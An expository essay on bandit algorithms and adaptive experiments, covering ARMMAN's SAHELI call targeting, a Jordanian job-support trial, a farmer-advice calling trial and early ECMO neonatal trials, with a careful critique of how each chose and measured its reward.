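Suppose a woman has stopped listening, and her chance of listening next week is 0.30 without a call and 0.45 with one. If the planner looks only one week ahead, her Whittle index is the difference, 0.15.

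Later weeks can change the ranking. Suppose that once this woman is listening, she has an 80% chance of still listening the week after, and that a call makes no difference while she is listening. If each week counts 90% as much as the one before, her index is:

W = (0.45 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.9 × (0.80 − 0.30)) ≈ 0.27

The numerator is the gain in the first week, and dividing by the denominator adds the later weeks of listening that follow from it. A second woman might respond more strongly to a call, with her chance of listening rising from 0.30 to 0.50, but have only a 0.30 chance of listening the week after that. Her index is 0.20 however far ahead the planner looks. A planner who looked only one week ahead would therefore phone her, but counting later weeks would change the choice to the first woman.

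In *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021), Mate, Madaan and colleagues simulated a mix of women who sometimes missed messages but came back unaided and women who rarely came back once they had stopped. In this deliberately difficult case, a rule that looked only one week ahead did worse than picking women at random, while the Whittle index did well throughout. The case was plausible, because Mate and colleagues estimated that 48% of the women in their field trial had less than a 20% chance of starting to listen again without a call.

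Nobody knew the four probabilities for a woman who had just enrolled, and few women in the old records had ever received a call. The first deployed version therefore sorted past participants into 20 groups with similar listening patterns and pooled the records within each group. It assigned each new woman to a group using details such as her age, schooling, income and phone ownership. Everyone in the same group and state had the same index, so the calculation produced only 40 index values.

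This version learned in advance from old records. It always gave the available calls to the women with the highest indexes and, unlike Eva, set none aside for exploration. If its estimate of how one group responded to calls was wrong, and the group's index was too low for it to get any, the system could not detect the error.

### One call per woman

ARMMAN also limited how often health workers could phone the same woman, at first to once every four weeks. In pilot tests, 30% of women who weren't listening started again after a first call, but only 20% did after a repeat call three weeks later. The team lengthened the gap to 12 weeks, and later allowed only one call per woman.

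The 12-week gap between calls was a constraint, not part of the reward. The researchers implemented it by adding "sleeping" states that a woman must pass through after a call before she can get another, so her index accounts for the fact that a call today rules out one next week. These states brought the total to 26 per woman, which made the index slow to compute. Treating the gap as permanent cut the total to four and made the calculation about 25 times faster. The indexes changed little, because weeks that far ahead have little effect on them.

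The drop from 30% to 20% doesn't prove that repeat calls were a poor use of time. Women who needed a second call had probably been harder to persuade, and both figures include some who would have started listening again anyway. A second call to one woman might have added more listening than a first call to someone far down the list. But ARMMAN also wanted to treat women with respect, and it discouraged repeated calls to those whose listening hadn't changed. It could have added a penalty for repeat calls to the reward, as the Kenyan researchers did for overloaded mediators, but someone would then have had to decide how many weeks of listening would justify an unwelcome call.

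### Accurate predictions and good call lists

The early versions of SAHELI had a second mismatch, between what the researchers trained the model to do and what ARMMAN used it for. In the usual two-stage method, a neural network learns to predict each woman's four probabilities, and the program then calculates the indexes from these predictions. The training rewards accuracy for every woman, including the thousands who will never come near the top of the list.

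A more accurate model can produce a worse list of women to call. Suppose a call would raise one woman's chance of listening by 15 percentage points and another's by 10, and there is time for only one call. A model that predicts gains of 12 and 13 points is off by 3 points for each woman, but it ranks the wrong woman first. A model that predicts gains of 30 and 5 points is much less accurate but ranks the right woman first.

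Wang, Verma and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, developed a way to train the network on the quality of the final list. The network predicts the probabilities, and the program turns them into indexes and then into a choice of whom to phone. Off-policy evaluation, the approach that the Greek team used to compare Eva with random testing, estimates from past records how much listening that choice would have produced. The training then adjusts the network's weights, w, to increase the estimate. It finds the direction of the adjustment with the chain rule from calculus:

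d(listening)/dw = d(listening)/d(choice) × d(choice)/d(indexes) × d(indexes)/d(predictions) × d(predictions)/dw

Each factor measures how much a small change at one step affects the next. If the method simply picked the top 300 women during training, one factor would usually be zero, because most small changes in the indexes don't change who is picked. The method therefore uses a smooth version of the choice during training.

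This method, called decision-focused learning, aligned the predictions with the reward but did not make the reward a better proxy for mothers' health. If anything, the quality of the proxy matters more once a system gets better at maximising it.

### Did the calls keep women listening?

Mate and colleagues ran the first field trial in 2021, before SAHELI went into regular use. They divided 23,003 women at random into three groups of about 7,700. For seven weeks, health workers phoned an average of 225 women a week in each of the first two groups. The bandit chose whom to call in the first group, and health workers called women in the second in order of enrolment. Women in the third group got a call from a health worker only if they asked for one.

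The researchers counted "engagement drops". For each week after the start, they subtracted the number of women listening from the number listening at the start, then added up the differences. A woman who stopped listening for five weeks added five drops. The group without calls had 1,944 drops. The bandit's group had 622 fewer, a reduction of 32% (p = 0.044), while the group called in rotation had 101 fewer, or 5% (p = 0.740). Compared with rotation, the bandit reduced drops by 28% (p = 0.098).

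The first p-value is just below the usual threshold of 0.05 and implies a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 63% for the reduction, so the benefit could have been large or almost nothing. The comparison with rotation, which tests whether the algorithm was worth using, has a p-value above 0.05, but Mate and colleagues count it as significant because they use a threshold of 0.1.

Part of the bandit's advantage came from calling only women who weren't listening in the first week, whereas 64% of the calls in rotation went to such women. Even among these women, 31% of those the bandit chose were listening by week seven, compared with 14% under rotation, although some would have come back without a call. Phoning women at random from among those who had stopped listening would have been a harder comparison for the bandit, but neither this trial nor the next one included it.

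The second trial compared the two training methods. It had three groups of 3,000 women, two of which got 300 calls a week for six weeks, according to Verma and colleagues. The group without calls had 1,765 engagement drops. Decision-focused learning prevented 560 drops, or 31%, and the two-stage method prevented 181, or 10%. In the first trial, an earlier two-stage model had prevented 32% with calls to a much smaller share of the women each week. The two-stage models were built differently, but the large gap between their results also suggests that chance plays a big part.

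Once the system was in regular use, Verma, Singh and colleagues compared 5,000 women eligible for SAHELI's calls with an equal number who got none. Over 12 weeks, the first group had 30.5% fewer engagement drops and listened to 60,000 more seconds of messages in total, an average of 12 seconds per woman.

The three results together are good evidence that the calls increased the reward, but weaker evidence that the algorithm chose better than a sensible manual rule would have. Tambe and Taneja write in *Making every call count*, Google's public account of the work, that about 30% of the women at highest risk of dropping out stayed in the programme as a result. The trials found a 30% reduction in lost weeks of listening, which is a different measure.

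### Did more listening change what mothers did?

For its first few years, the project judged SAHELI by the same number that it maximised. Dasgupta, Hedge and colleagues (2024) were the first to try another measure, in *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions*. They enrolled 60,464 women and had health workers phone about 12,000 of them. Later they surveyed only women with little schooling, a low income or no phone of their own, asking 20 questions about health and the programme. Of the 6,448 women they tried to reach, 3,376 answered.

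A call led mothers to listen for an average of 7.4 more seconds per message over the next 12 messages, or 89 seconds in total (95% interval 46 to 133). The effect is clear, but it amounts to listening to about one extra message in three months.

The survey results were much less clear. The main analysis paired 218 women whose listening improved relative to other women's after a call with similar women who got no call. This favours the calls, because only the called women were chosen for having improved. Even so, the difference in overall scores was not significant (p = 0.13), and it was smaller when the comparison covered all the matched women. The strongest result on health knowledge was for a question about how a baby responds when its mother smiles or talks (p = 0.002).

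Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025) then ran a larger test with new questions, reported in *Beyond Listenership*. They enrolled 34,453 women in three monthly cohorts and randomly divided each cohort into an intervention group and a control group. The algorithm selected 4,495 women from each group. Health workers phoned those selected from the intervention group, and 3,469 answered. Nobody in the control group got a call, but the algorithm's choices showed who would have got one. Between June and October 2024, the team surveyed 701 women from the intervention group and 850 from the control group, leaving out women who had given birth before the call. The interviewers didn't know which group a woman was in.

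Dasgupta and colleagues base their main findings on the first two cohorts. They list results for 22 questions and highlight three of them. The table shows these three and some of the others.

| Question | Control | Called | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking iron after delivery | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Still taking calcium after delivery | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Baby weighed 2.5 kg or more at birth | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |
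| Knew the baby's birth weight | 99.1% | 99.3% | 1.000 |
| Took the recommended iron in pregnancy | 83.6% | 82.7% | 0.777 |
| Took the recommended calcium in pregnancy | 83.6% | 83.4% | 0.993 |
| Said that babies should feed at night | 98.2% | 96.2% | 0.103 |
| Knew that a three-month-old smiles back | 69.7% | 72.4% | 0.406 |

Google reports that women were 22% more likely to take iron, 28% more likely to take calcium and nearly 9% better at reporting their babies' birth weights. These are the relative changes in the first three rows. The absolute gains are about 5, 6 and 7 percentage points.

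If the calls had no effect and the 22 answers were independent, chance alone would produce two or more p-values below 0.05 about 30% of the time. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of questions, lowering it to 0.05 / 22, or about 0.002. None of the three results passes this correction or the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg method. Verma and colleagues describe iron and calcium after delivery as the focus of the study, but even if those had been the only two questions, the calcium result would have needed a p-value below 0.025.

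The iron result is not statistically significant at the usual threshold, even without a correction for multiple comparisons. The answers on night feeding differ almost as strongly in the opposite direction, favouring women who got no call. The 2024 result on how babies respond did not reappear in answers to a similar question in the new survey.

The birth-weight result has a different problem, because the scoring counted an answer as correct only if the baby weighed 2.5 kg or more, the usual cut-off for a healthy weight. A mother who accurately remembered that her baby weighed 2.2 kg got no credit. Nearly every woman in both groups said she knew the weight, so the result can't show that the calls improved this knowledge. Dasgupta and colleagues and Google's account both present it, however, as a sign that mothers were keeping track of their babies' health.

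The share of women without a "correct" answer fell from 23.4% to 16.4%, or by almost a third. Read literally, this would mean that the calls led to fewer underweight babies. That would be a surprisingly large effect for one phone call, and supplements, the most obvious explanation, don't account for it, because women in the two groups took the recommended iron and calcium during pregnancy at nearly the same rates. Chance, or a difference between the groups that existed before the calls, is a more plausible explanation.

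The way the team formed the groups makes such a difference likely. The intervention group included only women who had answered the health worker's call, which removed 23% of those selected. The team couldn't remove the equivalent women from the control group, because health workers hadn't phoned that group. Women who answer calls from a health programme may also be more likely to take their supplements. Dasgupta and colleagues matched women in the two groups by Whittle index, but women with the same index can differ in how readily they answer the phone. Everyone in the comparison had to answer the survey call, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. A safer analysis would have compared everyone the algorithm selected in both groups, whether or not they answered the health worker's call.

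In the third cohort, the two groups' survey answers did not differ significantly. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that women in this cohort already listened more, even without calls, and that the messages repeat the most important advice, so a little extra listening might have taught them nothing new. This is plausible, but it is an after-the-fact explanation for leaving more than a third of the enrolled women out of the main findings. The paper reports the combined results for all three cohorts only in its appendix. The choice matters because, if the calls made no difference to calcium use in the third cohort, the gain over all three would be about 4 points instead of 6, with a p-value of about 0.1.

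If the explanation is right, the reward was flawed. Calls increased listening in the third cohort too, so the algorithm was rewarded for them despite no detectable gain in what mothers knew or did. Giving less credit for extra weeks of listening from women who already listened often would have led the algorithm to direct more of the calls to other women.

There is still a reasonable case for the calls. The women were assigned at random at the start, the interviewers were blind to the groups, and the earlier trials give some reason to expect an effect. It also makes sense to look for an effect on iron and calcium use after delivery, because women often stop taking supplements then and health workers seldom advise them about it. The women who got a call scored higher on 15 of the 22 questions. The survey was small. In the first two cohorts, it had an 80% chance of detecting a change in calcium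 use only if the true difference was about 8 points or more, so it could easily have missed a smaller but worthwhile benefit.

Even a confirmed health benefit would leave some doubt about whether listening is a good proxy for health, because the women in the intervention group also talked with a health worker. That conversation might have encouraged them to look after themselves, however many messages they heard afterwards. This is a serious possibility because a call added only about a minute and a half of listening in the 2024 study. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare calls about listening with equally friendly calls about something else.

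SAHELI probably got more women to listen, but nobody has yet shown whether the extra listening improved their health. Verma and colleagues conclude in their review that the latest research "confirmed" that higher engagement leads to better health behaviour, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

### Extending the work to Kilkari

The same researchers have worked on Kilkari, a much larger programme that India's health ministry launched in 2016 and ARMMAN runs. It sends each woman 72 weekly messages and serves about 3.2 million women at a time. The system tries to call each woman up to nine times a week but still fails to reach about 23% of them. To save capacity, it automatically removes anyone who listens to less than 25% of the messages for six weeks in a row. In the state of Odisha, more than half of the women who enrolled in January 2022 were out of the programme within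 six months. Listening therefore matters more directly in Kilkari than in mMitra, because women who listen too little lose the service.

*Improving Health Information Access in the World's Largest Maternal Mobile Health Program*, by Lalan, Verma and colleagues, describes CHAHAK, a system designed for Kilkari and tested on past data and in simulation. SAHELI's method would not have transferred directly because Kilkari has no records of women's age, income or schooling, and a woman's listening depends on several past weeks, not just the latest. CHAHAK instead predicts each woman's future listening from her call history, and chooses who should get a home visit from a community health worker and who should get an automated reminder.

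The reward is now the number of seconds a woman listens each week, which removes the arbitrary jump at 30 seconds. But the priority score doesn't match this reward exactly. It is the number of weeks a woman is expected to keep listening after a visit or reminder, divided by the number expected without one. A woman who would listen for three weeks with a visit instead of one scores 3, while a woman who would listen for 15 weeks instead of 10 scores only 1.5, although the visit would add five weeks for her and two for the first woman. This gives priority to women who are about to drop out, which may well be what ARMMAN wants, but it can reduce total listening. In an eight-week simulation with 4,000 women, the system still added 49.6 hours of listening, compared with 31.5 hours when the same number of visits and reminders went to women at random.

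A second algorithm in CHAHAK learns what time of day each woman tends to answer. It is a plain bandit that chooses among seven time slots, with an uncertainty bonus for those it has tried less often. In simulation, it cut the average number of attempts needed to reach a woman each week from 4.86 to about 2.5. Tambe and Taneja report a later short pilot of a model for choosing call times, with about 17,500 women in Odisha, in which pickup rates rose by up to 12% in some time slots. ARMMAN was still exploring nationwide use when they wrote.

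Answering the phone is an even less direct proxy for health than listening for 30 seconds. The value of listening may also depend on the subject of the message. A randomised trial of Kilkari linked exposure to the messages with greater use of reversible contraception, but not with more exclusive breastfeeding.

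## What if the benefit arrives after the reward is measured?

ARMMAN got new listening data on each woman every week. Employment programmes have to wait longer for results, because someone who gets help today may not find a job for months. In 2019 the International Rescue Committee (IRC), an aid organisation, ran one in three Jordanian cities, using a bandit algorithm to choose what help each jobseeker got. The algorithm learned from whether people had a job six weeks later, but at that point none of the options seemed to have had much effect. Later surveys found that one option, a small cash grant, had helped Syrian refugees considerably.

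The trial enrolled 1,663 Syrians and 2,107 Jordanians who were willing to take low-skilled jobs at about the minimum wage. Everyone got 4 Jordanian dinars (about $5.60) and a leaflet on job interviews, and the control group got nothing more. The cash option added 65 dinars (about $92), enough for roughly ten weeks of a refugee's job search. The information option covered interviews and workers' legal rights. The psychological support option, or "nudge", consisted of a planning calendar, a video and text-message reminders.

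Caria and colleagues designed the trial with IRC staff, mainly to get participants into formal jobs but also to learn how well each option worked. They write that they chose the six-week measure largely because of the objectives of the IRC and its donors.

### How the algorithm assigned people

These two aims conflict. Plain Thompson sampling soon stops using options that look poor. This is good for participants, but it leaves too little data to measure what those options do. Caria and colleagues therefore mixed Thompson sampling with a fixed share of equal assignment, and called the result the Tempered Thompson Algorithm. A person's chance of getting a particular option was:

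chance = (1 − γ) × p + γ / k

Here p is the probability, given the results so far, that the option leads to the highest employment rate in that person's group. There were k = 4 options, including the control, and the team set the fixed share, γ, at 20%, so each option's chance of being assigned was always between 5% and 85%. With γ at 100% this would be an ordinary randomised trial, and with γ at zero it would be plain Thompson sampling.

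For the first six weeks there were no results, so each option had a 25% chance. After that, a statistical model used the answers of everyone who had enrolled at least six weeks earlier to generate 10,000 plausible sets of employment rates for the 16 groups. If cash had the highest rate for a group in 6,900 of those sets, p was 69%, and the chance of getting cash was 0.8 × 69% + 5%, or about 60%.

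Some of the groups were small, so the model pulled each group's result for an option towards that option's average across all 16 groups, much as Eva did with countries. The more alike the groups' results were, the stronger the pull. To account for uncertainty about the average and the strength of the pull, the model drew new values for both in each of the 10,000 sets.

The model shared information between groups but not between options. In the control group, 7.7% of men and 3.1% of women were working at six weeks. Low employment among women with one option would suggest low employment with the others too, but the model did not use this information. It could therefore overestimate an option that few women had tried, because it pulled the estimate towards an average that included men. Caria and colleagues suggest a model that would correct this in future trials.

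### What the surveys found

The table shows the effects for Syrians as percentage-point changes in the share with wage work, compared with the control group. The p-values are in brackets.

| | Six weeks | Two months | Four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group's employment rate | 2.7% | 9.1% | 5.2% |
| Effect of cash | +1.3 (0.123) | +5.2 (0.017) | +3.8 (0.027) |
| Effect of information | −0.4 (0.626) | +4.7 (0.036) | +1.9 (0.148) |
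| Effect of nudge | +0.5 (0.348) | +3.5 (0.081) | +0.3 (0.449) |

At four months, cash had raised Syrians' employment from 5.2% to 9.0% and their earnings by about 65%. The evidence is good but not conclusive, because the p-value for the employment effect rises from 0.027 to 0.081 after a correction for testing three options. No option clearly raised Jordanians' employment at any point.

With so little difference at six weeks, the algorithm had little to learn from. It favoured the nudge at first, began to reverse this after week 20, and ended with similar shares for all four options. Some groups were exceptions, such as Syrian women with neither a high-school education nor work experience, almost 60% of whom got cash in the last week.

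The paper's abstract reports that targeting raised employment by one percentage point, or 20%. That figure compares two rules that nobody had applied. Caria and colleagues estimate that giving each of the 16 groups its best option would raise six-week employment by 1.7 points over no help, while giving everyone the single best option would raise it by 0.6. The intervals around these estimates overlap. The actual participants gained about 0.2 points over equal assignment, or eight extra jobs among 3,770 people. In a 2021 draft, Caria and colleagues wrote that "there are gains from targeting". In the accepted version, they call the evidence suggestive, but the abstract still makes the same claim.

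Even 1.7 points may be too high. Picking the highest of four noisy estimates in each of 16 groups will often select an option that was merely lucky. Caria and colleagues argue that their model already allows for this, but it does so only if its assumptions are right. *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* avoids the problem by choosing the rule from earlier participants' results and testing it on later participants. This method puts the gain over no help at six weeks at 0.3 points (95% interval −2.0 to 2.5), though it tends to give low estimates because its early rules rest on little data. For Syrians at two months, the gain is much clearer, at 7.1 points (1.3 to 13.0). Much of that probably came from the cash itself rather than from matching people to options, since cash alone raised Syrians' employment by 5.2 points.

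### Was the benefit late, or did the first survey miss it?

The control group's figures suggest that the survey was part of the problem. Among Syrians who got no extra help, reported employment more than tripled between six weeks and two months, then fell by almost half. One interviewer, whom participants had never met, made the six-week calls and asked only whether they had wage work. The IRC officers who had enrolled them made the later calls. Caria and colleagues think that many Syrians trusted these officers more and were more willing to mention informal work. They found that many of the extra jobs reported at two months paid just below the formal minimum wage, which supports this explanation.

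Familiar interviewers could also have inflated the effect of cash, but they probably don't explain all of it. Someone who had received $92 might have felt obliged to report good news to an officer they knew. However, Jordanians also spoke to familiar officers, and those who got cash reported no more work than the control group.

Some real delay is also plausible. The grant paid for job search, which takes time. Two months after enrolling, Syrians who got cash had sent about 1.7 job applications in the previous month, compared with 1.2 in the control group. One Syrian woman said she had spent the money on medical care, which allowed her to start looking for work, and she eventually found a factory job.

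The trial can't separate the two explanations, because the interviewer and the delay changed together. Measuring the reward later would have helped if people needed more time to find work. If Syrians didn't want to tell a stranger about informal jobs, a later call from the same stranger would have missed those jobs too.

The reward also left out benefits other than work. Jordanians who got cash scored 0.1 standard deviations higher on a well-being index at two months, with no gain in employment. At four months they were slightly, but not significantly, less likely to be working than the control group. Caria and colleagues suggest that the money may have let some of them turn down undesirable jobs, and the algorithm would have counted each refusal as a failure.

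### How an early reward can phase out the better option

In Jordan, the six-week reward was mostly uninformative, but a reward that favours the worse option would do more harm. Suppose a programme offers jobseekers either interview coaching or a training course. At six weeks, 12% of those who got coaching are working, compared with 5% of those on the course, who have had less time to apply for jobs. By four months, 20% of those who took the course are working, but still only 12% of those who got coaching.

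After 200 people have tried each option, 24 of those coached and 10 of those who took the course have jobs at six weeks. Starting from no prior knowledge, the probability that the course is better is about 0.6%. Plain Thompson sampling would therefore send only about six of the next 1,000 people to the course, and about 120 of the 1,000 would be working at four months, compared with 160 if they were assigned by coin toss. More six-week data would reduce the number working further, because even fewer people would be sent to the course.

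With γ at 20% and two options, the course would keep just over 10% of people, or about 105 of the next 1,000, and 128 of the 1,000 would be working at four months. The fixed share does little for these participants. Its main use is to put enough people on the course for a survey at four months to show that it works, provided someone carries out that survey.

Caria and colleagues chose the 5% minimum so that the standard error of any option's estimated effect would be at most 5 percentage points. An error that large would have been too imprecise to detect the benefit they later found. If cash had been at its minimum throughout, only about 80 of the Syrians in the four-month survey would have received it. The standard error of their employment rate alone would have been about 3 points, so a gain of 3.8 points would have been hard to distinguish from chance. The trial could detect the effect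 because the six-week results differed so little between options that each kept a share of roughly a quarter. The minimum was more useful in groups where the algorithm moved away from equal shares. For example, it preserved a small control group among the Syrian women who mostly got cash.

### Bringing later benefits into the reward

The simplest remedy is to measure the reward later, but this leaves the algorithm less time to adapt. Enrolment in Jordan lasted 42 weeks, so a six-week delay left 36 weeks for adaptation. A two-month delay would have left about 33 weeks, a four-month delay about 25, and a one-year delay none. Later surveys reach fewer participants. About 1% were missing at six weeks and 4.5% at four months. The pandemic also forced the team to cancel a survey planned for six months.

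Caria and colleagues simulated the trial with employment at two months as the reward. They estimate that 13.4% of participants would then have been working, compared with 12.4% under equal assignment and 11.2% with no help. The simulation treats the estimated two-month effects as the true ones, including any part that was due to chance, so the real advantage would probably have been smaller. Still, the two-month survey was a better choice of reward. The trial would have lost about three weeks of learning by waiting for it, but the survey seems to have recorded jobs that the six-week call missed.

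If nobody can wait, researchers can try to predict the later outcome from early signs. Cancer researchers do something similar when they use tumour size as a stand-in for survival. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early outcomes into one prediction:

index = E[later outcome | early outcomes, personal characteristics]

Researchers use past records that contain both early and later outcomes to estimate the later outcome expected from each early one. They then assign that estimate, called an index, to each person in the new trial. Suppose that in past records 50% of people who were working at six weeks were also working at four months, compared with 15% of those who were looking for work and 4% of those who were doing neither. In a new trial, 5% of people are working at six weeks with or without a grant, but the grant raises the share looking for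 work from 40% to 50%. The average index is 11.8% with the grant and 10.7% without it. A reward based on the index would favour the grant, while one that counted only six-week jobs would not.

The method needs two assumptions, which *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) calls surrogacy and comparability. Surrogacy means that once we know the early outcomes, knowing who was treated doesn't help us predict the later one. Comparability means the link between early and later outcomes is the same in the old records as in the new trial. Comparability might fail if records of Jordanian jobseekers were used for Syrian refugees, who face different legal limits on their work.

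Six-week employment alone was a poor surrogate for four-month employment in Jordan. Caria and colleagues found that cash raised Syrians' employment at four months by 3.8 points, and still by 3.7 points when they compared people with the same employment status at six weeks. For cash, then, six-week employment contained almost none of the information the algorithm needed. A joint test of all three options did not reject surrogacy at the usual threshold (p = 0.081), and the researchers conclude that early employment was not systematically misleading, "though it is not very informative".

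Adding job search to the index might have helped, but an algorithm that gave job applications too much weight would have wrongly moved people from cash to the nudge. At two months, the nudge had increased Syrians' applications more than cash had, but at four months it had almost no effect on employment.

The method has worked better over longer periods. In a job-training experiment in California, Athey and colleagues found that employment in the first six quarters could stand in for a nine-year follow-up and reduce the standard error by 35%. But six quarters is longer than the whole enrolment period in Jordan. *Impatient Bandits* (2025), a paper on recommender systems, treats early signs as imperfect evidence to use while waiting for the final result. This is safer than treating them as a full substitute, but it still requires past data on how early signs relate to final results.

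A third remedy is to keep a control group, or keep assigning a share of people equally across the options, for as long as the programme runs, and to follow those people for longer. Nobody has to guess which early signs matter, but some people will miss out on the best option. By the Jordan estimates, about four fewer people were in work at four months for every 100 Syrians placed in the control group instead of the cash group.

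*Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* (2026) proposes a share that shrinks over time, in proportion to 1/∛t for the t-th person. If it starts at 100%, it falls to 10% by the thousandth person and 1% by the millionth. This would expose fewer people to poor options than a constant 20%, but it would provide less new data on late effects, which is a drawback if the job market changes.

Staff judgement is available immediately. At the start of the trial, Caria and colleagues asked 20 IRC staff to forecast employment at six weeks. Cash ranked first in the typical forecast of both local staff and senior staff in New York. Local staff expected 20% of cash recipients to be working, several times the true figure. The algorithm could have started from such forecasts instead of treating all the options alike, but overconfident forecasts would have slowed its learning.

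Recent research has produced more new methods than new adaptive trials of social programmes. *Adaptive experiments with observational data* (2026) uses a surrogate index to decide whom to recruit and how to assign them, with the goal of estimating a long-term effect as precisely as possible. In *Demonstration Experiments* (2026), Imbens, Masoero and colleagues simulate a trial of cash transfers designed only to show that some option helps some group. Their reward is an option's effect divided by the variability of its results, so it can favour a small, consistent benefit over a larger but more variable one.

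Switzerland's migration agency avoided the delay by using an algorithm trained on past records that already included refugees' later employment. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (2026) reports employment gains from using it to decide where refugees should live. The agency measured employment from official registers, so no interviewer could influence the answers, but registers probably miss informal work. The algorithm did not adapt during the trial, so it depended on the patterns in those past records still holding.

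### Choosing a policy for later

The Jordan algorithm was meant mainly to help the people in the trial. In *Adaptive Treatment Assignment in Experiments for Policy Choice*, Kasy and Sautmann (2021) instead wanted to find the best option for everyone who would come afterwards. They gave no weight to participants' own results, reasoning that participants would be few by comparison.

They tried their method in June 2019 with Precision Agriculture for Development (PAD), a charity that gives farmers advice by phone. PAD wanted to enrol rice farmers in Odisha, India, in a service called Ama Krushi. PAD tested automated calls at 10 a.m. and 6:30 p.m., each with either no warning or a text message an hour or a day before. The reward was 1 if a farmer answered five questions during the call, and 0 otherwise. PAD called 10,000 numbers in 17 waves, usually one every two days, and had the results of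 each wave before the next began.

Kasy and Sautmann used a variant of Thompson sampling called exploration sampling. If p is the probability that an option is the best, its share of the next wave is proportional to p × (1 − p), so no option can get more than half of a wave. After the last wave, the 10 a.m. call with a text message an hour before had a 75% chance of being the best, and its closest rival had 13%. Exploration sampling would have given them about 45% and 27% of another wave, instead of the 75% and 13% under Thompson sampling, because the main remaining question was which of the leading options was better.

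Kasy and Sautmann compared the methods in simulations based on earlier experiments. The table shows one simulation, with ten waves. The last column is the average gap between participants' success rate and the rate they would have had with the best option.

| Method | Runs that identified the best option | Average loss to participants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal assignment | 93.3% | 17.8 points |
| Thompson sampling | 98.2% | 4.2 points |
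| Exploration sampling | 98.9% | 7.0 points |

Exploration sampling was slightly better than Thompson sampling at finding the best option, but its participants did worse. Kasy and Sautmann also claimed to have proved that no other method that assigns half the sample to the best option could reduce the expected loss from a wrong final choice faster. *Policy Choice and Best Arm Identification* (2021) gives a counterexample. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Kasy and Sautmann's correction keeps the results on how the method divides people among options, but claims optimality only for a different measure, the estimated probability of choosing the wrong option. The correction doesn't affect the simulations.

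In Odisha, 19.3% of farmers answered all five questions when PAD texted them an hour before calling at 10 a.m., compared with 14.5% when it called in the evening without texting first. The rate over the whole trial was 18.0%. Assigning equal numbers of farmers to each calling method would have produced a rate of about 17.2%, or roughly 90 fewer farmers answering all five questions.

The reward arrived quickly because it measured only the response to a call. *Adaptive treatment assignment in experiments for policy choice*, the charity's record of the trial under its newer name, PxD, lists the outcome as "service engagement". Nobody measured whether the farmers followed the advice, harvested more rice or earned more. This reward is reasonable for choosing a time to call as long as the farmers who respond to each kind of call benefit equally from the service. But the morning call might reach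 more people who need advice less.

An organisation choosing a policy for later use can check this kind of assumption more easily than one trying to help participants during the trial. It can assign people using a quick reward, then wait for later outcomes before making its final choice. PAD could have followed the farmers through a harvest before settling on a call time, but the leading options differed by less than two percentage points, which would hardly have justified the cost.

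## What have adaptive clinical trials taught about choosing an outcome?

Medical researchers began using patients' results to decide how to assign treatments to later patients in the 1980s, decades before Greece or ARMMAN did anything similar. In this technique, called response-adaptive randomisation, the reward is whichever result changes the odds of getting each treatment. These are field trials whose results have to convince doctors who took no part in them, which makes the outcome harder to choose.

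### Newborns and the urn

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) pumps a patient's blood through an artificial lung outside the body so that the real lungs can rest. By 1982, doctors at the University of Michigan had used it on dozens of dying newborns, and most of the larger babies had survived. The doctors wanted a randomised trial but did not want to withhold ECMO from half the babies. *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure* (Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues, 1985) describes their compromise, a rule called randomised play-the-winner that nobody had yet used in a clinical study.

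The rule works like drawing balls from an urn that starts with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional treatment. For each baby, the statisticians draw a ball, assign that treatment and put the ball back. They add an ECMO ball if a baby recovers on ECMO or dies on conventional treatment, and a conventional ball if a baby recovers on conventional treatment or dies on ECMO. Once they have added ten balls of one kind, they stop drawing and give every later baby the treatment with the better results.

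| Baby | ECMO balls | Conventional balls | Chance of ECMO | Treatment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | ECMO | Recovered |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 67% | Conventional | Died |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 75% | ECMO | Recovered |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 80% | ECMO | Recovered |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 91% | ECMO | Recovered |

Babies 5 to 9 also got ECMO and recovered. By the time the tenth baby recovered, the statisticians had added ten ECMO balls, nine for recoveries on ECMO and one for the death on conventional treatment. That met the stopping rule, and two more babies then got ECMO without a draw. In total, 11 babies got ECMO and left hospital alive, and one got conventional treatment and died.

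The rule produces results this lopsided fairly often. If every baby on ECMO recovers and every other baby dies, it has a 36% chance of giving conventional treatment to no more than one of the first ten. Bartlett and colleagues wrote that they should have started with two or three pairs of balls. Three pairs would have cut that chance to 13%, but on the same assumption, the average number of babies who received conventional treatment and died would have risen from two to about three.

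### What did one control patient prove?

Bartlett and colleagues concluded that their study "proves that ECMO improves survival". They based part of their argument on patients outside the randomised comparison. More than 90% of similar babies had died in their unit before it had ECMO. In the months after the trial, another ten babies met the entry criteria. All eight who got ECMO survived, and the two who didn't get it died.

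Critics replied that the trial provided almost no evidence about conventional treatment, and that the only baby who received it was the sickest in the study. The biostatistician James Ware and a colleague also objected to the error rate. The Michigan team had designed the rule to have at least a 95% chance of picking the better treatment if survival rates differed by 40 percentage points or more. But if the two treatments were equally good, such a rule would still pick the new one as better half the time.

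Ware's *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit* (1989) reports a second trial, at two Harvard hospitals in Boston. The team assigned babies in equal proportions to ECMO or conventional treatment until four had died on one of them, then gave all later babies the other. Four of the ten babies on conventional treatment died, compared with none of the nine on ECMO. After the switch, 19 of the next 20 babies on ECMO survived.

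Donald Berry, a statistician at the University of Minnesota, argued in a comment on Ware's paper that the Boston team should never have randomised. In his view, the Michigan results and older records already showed that ECMO worked. He wrote that an error rate of 50% described trials that might have happened rather than the results doctors had.

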